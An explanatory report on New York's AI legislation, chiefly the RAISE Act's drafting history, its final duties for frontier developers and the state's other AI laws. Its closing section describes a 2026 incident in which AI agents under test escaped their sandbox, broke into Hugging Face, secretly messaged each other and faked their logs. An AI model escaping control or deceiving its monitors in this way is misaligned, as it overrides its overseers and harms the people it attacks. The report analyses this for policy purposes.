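# New York's RAISE Act and the State's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence

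## New York's earlier AI laws: government software, chatbots, prices and public computing

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York has other rules on AI, some older than the RAISE Act and some newer. Most concern more ordinary software that screens job applicants, helps price insurance policies, keeps lonely people company or sets the prices shoppers see. Several are in force. Two lost most of their content within eight weeks of the governor signing them, and the broadest proposal has failed twice.

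### Frontier models and training computation

The RAISE Act applies to "frontier models". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which is the final text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the familiar example.

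A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and rather longer in practice. Only a company that has a very large data center, or can afford to rent one, can do that much computation.

The threshold counts the operations used in training, rather than measuring what a model can do, mostly because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and experts disagree about the tests. A developer knows the computation in advance from the number of chips and the days it plans to run them. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, and a high threshold exempts small companies. But computation is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same computation,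 so a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as the ones the legislature meant to cover. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is an obvious gap. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the version the legislature first passed covered distilled models, but the final version does not.

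### How New York makes a law, and then changes it

A New York bill must pass both chambers of the legislature, the Senate and the Assembly, and then be signed by the governor. It has a number in each chamber, plus a letter that advances each time the sponsor amends it, so S7599-C is the third revision of Senate bill 7599. The regular session ends in June, but the governor can have until the end of the year to decide. The LOADinG Act, a law on state agencies' software, followed the usual pattern. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543*, it passed the Assembly on 6 June 2024 and went to Governor Kathy Hochul on 19 December, and she signed it two days later.

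Those months leave time for bargaining. A signed bill becomes a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes it. According to MultiState, the governor negotiates changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, then signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce the agreed changes separately. The changes may be technical or may weaken the law a great deal. Berman and Oberfield (2025) note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has actively used chapter amendments as an alternative to the veto.

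New York also replaced the text of the RAISE Act after it was signed. When Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, S8828, became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. This practice makes it harder to find out what a New York law requires, because a news story from June, or even from the day of the signature, may describe duties that never came into force.

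New York's attorney general, currently Letitia James, is the state's elected chief lawyer and can sue companies for civil penalties and injunctions. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates banks and insurers. Under the RAISE Act, an office inside DFS receives developers' reports, and the attorney general sues developers who violate the act.

### Insurers, banks and the state's own software

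The Department of Financial Services (DFS) began addressing AI at the companies it already supervised. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, of July 2024, applies to insurers that use AI, or outside data about consumers, to decide whom to cover and at what price. The insurer must be able to show that the system does not discriminate unfairly. The insurer first tests whether the results disproportionately harm a protected group. If they do, it must have a legitimate and lawful explanation, and even then it must look for a less discriminatory way to reach the same business goal. The insurer remains responsible even if it buys the system from a vendor. The letter explains how DFS interprets existing insurance law and adds no new penalty.

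A second DFS letter, from October 2024, tells banks, insurers and other licensees how the department's existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI. For example, it covers criminals who imitate an executive's voice to get a payment approved, and the personal data that a firm's own AI tools collect. Like the insurance letter, it creates no new requirements. DFS therefore had some experience of asking companies about their models before the legislature gave it a role under the RAISE Act, but that experience was with insurance pricing and bank security, which are very different from biological weapons or loss of control.

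The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) went beyond guidance by binding state agencies and anyone acting for them. Its sponsor was Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. An agency could not use software to help decide on public benefits, or on matters that materially affect a person's rights, safety or welfare, unless trained people with the power to change the decision kept it under continuing review. The agency also had to assess the system's accuracy, bias, security and foreseeable misuse before using it, and repeat the assessment at least every two years. If the assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. The Act also barred agencies from using automation to dismiss state workers or take over their duties. It had no penalty clause.

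It defined an automated system broadly, as any software that uses algorithms to automate, support or replace human decisions, apart from things like spreadsheets and spellcheckers. Former employees of the state tax department said in Law360's *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (2024) that this definition could cover the ordinary automation that helps the department spot problems among millions of tax returns. That was a fair reading, since nearly everything a computer does involves algorithms.

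The chapter amendment, S822 of the New York State Senate (2025), narrowed the definition, repealed the human review and the impact assessments, and removed the Act's name. Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported. Because the original duties were to start a year after the first signature, no agency ever had to comply with them. The amendment kept the protections for workers, a public inventory of the state's AI systems, and a requirement that each agency publish a yearly list of the tools it uses in hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.

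Gonzalez tried again within months. S7599-C of the New York State Senate (2025) restored the impact assessments and the duty to stop using biased tools, and extended both to counties, cities, school districts and the public universities. The section on assessments refers to tools "with continued and operational meaningful human review", but no other section plainly requires that review, which is an important gap in the drafting. Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025, the same day as the RAISE Act. According to BillTrack50's *NY S08831*, she signed another chapter amendment on 13 February 2026, which again removed the assessments.

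In late 2026 the state agencies' lists and the inventory remain in place. Under S8831 of the New York State Senate (2026), local governments, schools and public universities must also publish lists of their hiring tools, but only "to the extent feasible". The worker protections now cover these bodies' employees too and expire on 1 July 2028. The provisions the unions bargained for survived both rounds almost intact, but the proposed protections for people applying for benefits did not survive either round.

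### The New York AI Act

Gonzalez's other large bill, the New York AI Act (S1169), is aimed at private companies. It concerns algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system contributes to unjustified worse treatment or results for a protected group. Version B of the Senate bill covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, housing, health care, credit or legal services. Developers of these systems and the businesses that use them, called "deployers", would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination.

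A landlord who uses an AI system to help decide on rental applications would have to tell applicants at the outset, and confirm within ten days that the system was used. An applicant who is turned down could contest the result, add information and have a trained person review it. The landlord would have 45 days to answer, with one extension of the same length. The system's developer would have to pay for an independent audit every year. The landlord would need an audit within six months of starting to use the system, a second a year later and one every two years after that. Both would have to file reports with DFS. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation from a developer and $10,000 from a deployer, such as the landlord. State and local government would be exempt.

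The most contested part was the private right to sue, which version A contained. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* that it would prompt a rush of lawsuits against small firms that could not afford a trial and would have to settle. The Council objected even more to a presumption of liability, which a defendant could overturn only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. It also argued that anti-discrimination law already applies to AI, and it could cite the attorney general's office for this.

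The Council also objected to the cost of the audits. At a Senate hearing on 15 January 2026, a representative of the audit firm Schellman estimated that a first audit would cost $20,000 to $50,000, which the Council called unreasonable for small businesses. Version B lets a company use one of its own employees as auditor if an outside audit would cost more than one percent of what the company is worth. If an audit costs $50,000, every business worth less than $5 million is exempt from hiring an outside firm. The Council's objection that there is no established profession of AI auditors, and no agreed standard for them to apply, is stronger, although version B does accept audits under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

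O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) reports that in the last weeks of the session the sponsors removed the private right to sue and added protection for companies with a documented risk program. These concessions were smaller than they look, because Version B keeps the presumption when a court considers whether to dismiss a case early. It also writes the new duty into section 296 of the Executive Law, part of the state's Human Rights Law, under which individuals can already bring discrimination claims. No court has decided whether that would have let them sue over an AI system, because the bill did not pass.

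The Senate passed Senate Bill 1169 on 12 June 2025, but the bill died in the Assembly the following January, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. In May, the New York State Senate (2026) published a report on the January hearing. The bill went back to the Assembly on 3 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*. The session ended without a vote there. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) listed the bill among the measures left for future years.

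### Chatbots

Rules on chatbots have passed more easily. The first was part of the May 2025 state budget and took effect on 5 November. It covers "AI companions", defined as systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters (Cunningham, Witt and Acheson, 2026, *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). It does not cover customer-service bots or office tools.

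The operator of an AI companion must tell users clearly that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. It must also have a protocol with reasonable measures for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and at a minimum refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The law applies to users of every age and does not forbid AI companionship itself.

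The legislature has now gone much further in restricting chatbots for children. Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote a bill on what the Senate committee called "unsafe features" (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, 2026). When talking with a minor, a chatbot may not simulate emotion to create a false companionship, act as an unsupervised therapist or promote self-harm, among other prohibitions listed by City & State. Bores cited deaths such as that of the teenager Adam Raine. Technology and business groups opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1.com, reports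 that the bill has since become law and takes effect in June 2027, and lists it among the laws the attorney general can use against AI harms.

In the same session both chambers also passed a five-year moratorium on the sale of children's toys with chatbots inside them.

### Prices

The 2025 budget also contained the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. The act lets businesses keep using algorithms to set a customer's price from that customer's personal data, but they must display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" next to the price. The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation.

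The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to stop the law before it took effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The retailers said the required sentence was misleading and would make shoppers suspicious of what might be a discount. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the suit in October 2025. Courts are fairly lenient towards rules that make a business state facts about what it sells, and the judge found the sentence factual. The law took effect in November.

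Requiring disclosure does not prohibit setting individual prices from personal data, and in 2026 the attorney general pressed for a ban. The One Fair Price Act would bar retailers from doing this, with exceptions for loyalty programs and for senior and veteran discounts. It passed the Senate 39–21 and the Assembly 100–42. O'Donnell Solutions expected talks on a chapter amendment, including an exception for financial services.

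### What the governor did without the legislature

In January 2024 the Office of Information Technology Services, which runs the state's computer systems, issued a policy on agencies' own use of AI without legislation. Route Fifty's *New York governor pledges to ‘shape the trajectory’ of AI development* (2024) reports that agencies must keep human oversight over decisions that affect residents, document how their systems work, disclose them publicly and assess the risks of each new one. This is close to what the LOADinG Act would have made law a year later, so agencies still had a rule on human oversight after the Act's central sections were repealed. But an administration can rewrite its own policy at any time, and a policy gives residents much less to rely on than a statute.

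In February 2025 Hochul banned the Chinese chatbot application DeepSeek from the government devices and networks that the same office manages, citing foreign surveillance and censorship. The ban does not restrict what private citizens install.

Hochul's largest step was to pause permits for new data centers. In the last week of the 2026 session, the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, exempting projects already under construction. In July Hochul announced her own pause, which FingerLakes1.com describes in *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). For up to a year, the state will hold back discretionary environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centers, the very large kind that AI companies use, while existing centers keep running.

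The pause is meant to give officials time to write rules. The Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, is working on a requirement that data centers supply their own power or pay extra to draw it from the grid. Hochul cited East Fishkill, a town in Dutchess County, where a developer proposed a center that would need one gigawatt. The town board has since adopted a three-year moratorium of its own. In October the state was still preparing its rules and had not set final rates or dates.

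### Public computing and research

Besides restricting some uses of AI, the state has been paying for computers through Empire AI, a consortium that gives university researchers the kind of machines that otherwise only large technology companies can afford. Hochul proposed it in January 2024, and by October the first computers were ready at the University at Buffalo. The Simons Foundation, a research charity, contributed these computers and expert staff so that work could begin before the permanent center was built. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) called this some of the most robust computing power in the nation but gave no figure for its size.

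The original plan called for just over $400 million. The state would provide a $250 million capital grant and another $25 million over ten years through the State University of New York (SUNY), while the founding institutions and private donors would give more than $125 million. The 2025 budget added $90 million in capital grants. Researchers at the member institutions get computing time for work on subjects such as drug discovery, climate and education. The seven founders were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, SUNY, the City University of New York and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. By January 2026 the University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had joined. The RAISE Act exempts the consortium by name and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic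 research on AI.

Safety research started later and has a smaller budget. In January 2026 Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a SUNY campus. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP who also chairs Empire AI's board, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million for research facilities. According to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), the center will do basic technical research on the safety, security and transparency of AI models. When Hochul announced it, the center had no director or faculty, and the university was about to start looking for both.

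New York City's universities take part in this work largely through Empire AI. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in the city, said he wanted the computers for finding new uses for AI and for studying its limits and the policies that would keep it in the public interest.

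## How the RAISE Act was proposed, fought over and rewritten, March 2025 to March 2026

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, a fellow Democrat, introduced the same bill in the Senate on 27 March. In June, shortly before the bill passed, they removed parts of it, and Governor Hochul then made them replace most of the rest.

### What the bill lost before it passed

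The original text, published by the New York State Senate, applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Before releasing a model, they had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing mass casualties and similar disasters.

The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would see the unredacted documents, examine internal controls and list any failures to comply in a report signed by the lead auditor. The developer would publish a redacted version, and the attorney general could ask for the full one. This would have given the public an independent check on whether a company was following its own plan. According to Open States' *S 6953* (2025), the sponsors revised the bill on 3 June and again on 9 June, three days before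 it passed. The 9 June text does not require an audit.

The version the legislature passed also left out the bill's whistleblower protections. The March text barred developers from punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who warned the company or the attorney general of a serious risk, even if the company was breaking no law. A company that retaliated could owe each affected employee up to $10,000. After the vote, the lobbying firm O'Donnell Solutions still listed whistleblower protections among the bill's contents in its Monday Morning Memo (2025).

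The June text also omitted a requirement that a company planning its first model of this size publish a protocol before training it. The duties in the June text begin before deployment, so they do not cover the months when a company is training a model that someone could already steal.

The March text capped the penalty for a first violation at 5 percent of what a company had spent on computing, and for later violations at 15 percent. The June text replaced these with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both texts for a company that has spent $200 million. For one that has spent $2 billion, the original maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, so the change helped the biggest developers most.

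### The text of June 2025

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), from an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the version that passed. Under that version, a model counted as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing for its final training run cost more than $100 million. The text requires both conditions, although the summary in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) joins them with "or".

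The two tests set fairly similar thresholds. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 28 million hours on a modern AI chip, which costs about $100 million at $3.60 an hour. But computing tends to get cheaper, so a later model of the same size could have fallen below the cost threshold and escaped the law. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its computing cost more than $5 million, a minimum that the March text lacked. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* pointed out that developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models.

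The bill was about "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer's use, storage or release of a model had to cause or materially enable the harm. The harm also had to come from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

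Suppose a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen that killed 200 people. Under the March text, the attack would have counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely. The June text required much more. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the deaths, the terrorist's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be something that a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented.

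The written protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, cybersecurity and tests, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The tests had to cover misuse and modification of the model, and whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user. The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions, send copies to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and review it every year. For as long as the model was in use and five years afterward, the developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

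Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the same two offices. Besides actual critical harm, this covered a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who has them run it), a critical failure of the controls on it, and unauthorized use. Each of these four events counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt.

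The strictest provision barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training and evaluation, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only internally. The attorney general could seek penalties or an injunction, but the act gave private individuals no right to sue.

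### The votes

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025, and the Assembly passed it the same day. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript, records Senator Jeremy Cooney as the only opponent. The Senate also passed the 2026 amendment by 58 votes to 1, as secondary sources report. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), in the transcript for 28 January, records Senator Walczyk as the only opponent, with Cooney presiding. Walczyk also cast the only vote against five other bills that afternoon, so his vote is weak evidence of his views on AI.

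Neither senator explained his vote on the floor. The Senate did not debate the bill on either occasion, and in June only Gounardes spoke. The bill had support from both parties, and two of its 17 Senate sponsors were Republicans. But the lopsided vote is weak evidence that the bill had few opponents, because opponents could still take their case to the governor.

### The argument for the bill

The sponsors mainly argued that the companies had already agreed to do most of this. Many of the major developers had promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to, as Gounardes's office noted in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). A company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, which leaves more careful companies at a disadvantage. On the night the bill passed, Bores wrote, "Developers promised to keep us safe;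 this bipartisan bill ensures they keep that promise."

This is a strong argument for requiring plans and reports, since a company that means to keep its promise loses little if the promise becomes binding. It is a weaker argument for the ban on risky releases, because the ban let the state's lawyers and the courts second-guess a company that had fully followed its plan. To justify the ban, supporters also needed to argue that a company's plan might be inadequate.

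Gounardes also pointed to the technology's dangers, but he overstated them. On the Senate floor he said the technology "right now is fully capable of" creating chemical and biological weapons. His press release was more careful, citing OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

Safety advocates supported the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks (Zeff, 2025, *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, TechCrunch). The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in *AISN 57 The RAISE Act* that the bill would be the most significant state AI law in the country if Hochul signed it.

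### The objections and the replies

Industry groups, investors and AI companies objected first that the duties were vague. The bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or an "appropriate" safeguard, yet a developer that guessed wrong could owe $10 million. The objection had merit. Negligence law has always relied on reasonableness, and a more exact rule might soon have been out of date. But a court judging a car manufacturer can look at decades of crashes and at what other manufacturers do. Courts had no comparable record for AI models that help someone build a weapon, though the yearly audits might have helped to create that record.

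They also warned of a patchwork of state laws. A developer normally releases the same model across the whole country, so it would have to reconcile every state's definitions and deadlines and, in practice, follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that Congress was considering a block on state AI laws while New York's bill was passing. Gounardes answered that governments at every level should act and that the bill was a first step. In June 2025 that was a good answer, because there was no federal law and New York would have been the first state to require such plans. It became less convincing in September, when California adopted SB 53, its own law on frontier models, because New York could then avoid much of the conflict by using California's wording.

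The objection about open models was more technical. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download, run and modify. These developers cannot recall the weights or stop people from removing the safeguards, so a ban on risky releases could be harder on them than on a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

The sponsors had tried to deal with this in advance. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had worked on the bill and on SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Calvin told TechCrunch that the RAISE Act was designed to answer criticisms of such bills. It did not require a "kill switch", which nobody can build into a model that strangers run on their own machines. Nor did it hold companies responsible for critical harms because they had given someone else's frontier model further training. (Gounardes nevertheless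 told the Senate that companies needed a "pull-the-plug contingency plan", and that the bill was the answer.)

These limits and the $100 million threshold probably gave universities and small companies enough protection. A very large developer of open models still had reason to worry. Under the June text, it mattered whether an "alternative design" could have prevented a harm, and a court might have decided that keeping the weights private was such a design.

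### Who lobbied

City & State's *Albany Agenda* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among several bills that the technology industry lobbied against in 2025. Bores told TechCrunch that Silicon Valley's resistance was significant but unsurprising. When Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors claimed that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken it. Their statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), does not identify the spenders or break down the total, so the figure is only one side's claim.

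### Hochul's terms

The legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, almost six months after passing it. By then the governor had California's law to work from. MultiState reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's. The Senate's 58 votes were far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but New York's legislature very rarely overrides one, so the threat was credible. Bores negotiated a compromise that took much of its text from California's law and kept several provisions from the June bill.

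Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill was not specific enough and announced an agreement with the legislature on what Davis Wright Tremaine describe as "certain clarifications". That phrase understates the change, which would repeal every section of the new article.

The sponsors' statement of the same day is similarly confusing. It describes fines of up to $3 million and a new office in DFS, but neither was in the bill Hochul had just signed. Both were in an amendment that the legislature had not yet introduced. Whitford (2025), in *NY governor signs AI transparency law revised toward Calif. standard*, also reported the law in its revised form.

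Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the amendment, S8828, on 8 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor. The stricter June text was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so it was in force, at least on paper, for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment.

### What the rewrite removed

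S8828, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the June article and replaced it with a new one. The new article dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and the separate duty to implement appropriate safeguards against such a risk. It cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its section on violations no longer mentions injunctions.

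Under the June text, the attorney general could have used the ban to argue that a company's safety plan was too weak and that it should not have released the model. The new text drops the ban. A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The law therefore holds companies to their promises, as Bores wanted, but a company can later weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

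The state will also hear about fewer near misses. Under the June text, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now it is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury or falls under another listed kind of incident. The new text also drops the duty to keep test records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. These changes received less attention than the ban but may matter as much, because a regulator learns more from reports of several harmless thefts than from waiting until a theft hurts someone.

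Hochul, who had started from California's text, also made concessions. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, where California allows 15 days. The sponsors also gained the office in DFS, which can write rules and which the large developers must pay for. The June bill had no such office and would have sent the reports to the attorney general and the homeland security division without giving either new staff or money to read them.

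## What the final law requires, and who will enforce it

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of the RAISE Act, which takes up sections 1420 to 1429 of New York's General Business Law. The statute refers to the DFS office that will receive developers' reports only as "the office", but the state has since named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

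### Which companies and models the law covers

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are businesses under common control, so a small frontier developer that belongs to a company with revenue above that threshold counts as large.

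Suppose a company has $600 million in revenue, and its biggest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The company has no frontier model, so the law does not apply to it, however capable the model is. If the company uses another 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune that model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a large frontier developer.

Suppose a start-up has $100 million in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, tell DIGIT about critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But section 1427, which sets the penalties, applies only to large frontier developers, so the start-up could violate these requirements without owing a fine under that section. Few companies will be in this position, because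 that much computation costs about $200 million, but a well-funded start-up could be.

The law also covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A chatbot available to New Yorkers clearly qualifies, but a model that a company trains, tests and uses entirely in other states may not. This matters because some of the law's duties concern unreleased models.

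### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also describe how it secures unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, uses outside assessors and recognized standards, and governs this work internally. The framework must also address the risks of using models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

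The company decides what its framework says. New York took this list largely from California's SB 53, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A company could therefore write that it rarely uses outside assessors. It must review the framework at least once a year but needs to update it only "as appropriate".

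When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in a system card, the long document that leading companies already publish with a new model. Large developers also explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, which gives them some control over how often they must publish one.

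The law also bans certain false statements, which makes these documents more useful to the attorney general. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in a safety assessment should not lead to a fine.

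Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not expressly entitle DIGIT to see that version.

### What developers must report to the state

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can propose a different schedule and follow it if DIGIT agrees. These summaries may become the state's best source of information on unreleased models, since companies often use a new model in their own research before they sell it.

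All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

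A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but DIGIT has to review only the developers' reports.

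A developer may eventually be able to satisfy the incident reporting rules by following a federal standard instead. DIGIT would have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The developer would still have to send New York a copy of each report, and breaking the federal standard would violate the New York law. This option covers only incident reports and is separate from preemption, in which Congress would override the state's law whether or not New York agreed.

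### The break-in at Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters for the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

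The RAISE Act, had it been in force, would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if it involved a frontier model with some connection to New York. Outsiders cannot easily check whether enough computation went into either model for it to count as a frontier model. New Yorkers' use of GPT-5.6 Sol would connect that model to the state, but the unreleased model might have had no connection.

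Even if both models qualified, the definitions on weights and loss of control clearly would not fit, because they require death or bodily injury and no account of the break-in mentions any. The definition based on catastrophic risk almost certainly would not fit either. The law's list of catastrophic events includes an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control, but the event would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. A fall in a company's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, because section 1423 excludes lost equity value.

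The definition based on deception is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the evaluator METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. KQED describes California's law, which uses the same definition, as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. OpenAI could argue that getting around controls is part of hacking, so the test did invite the behavior.

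DIGIT would also have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company without anyone telling them to, which is good evidence that a worse attack could happen. But a break-in at a software company is far less serious than an event that kills 50 people, and the law does not specify how much the risk must increase.

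Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California governor's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. New York does not have to follow that reading, and Snow spoke before METR published its findings later that month. Still, a company that did not report the incident in New York could cite California's reading as evidence that it had acted reasonably. The June 2025 text would have made a report much more likely, since it covered autonomous behavior and failed controls even when nobody was hurt.

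OpenAI and the state would also have argued about the timing. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, long before the break-in. The company could say it did not yet know enough to believe an incident had occurred, and the state would need internal records to show otherwise.

OpenAI itself has asked California to widen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would cover the Hugging Face case without requiring an injury.

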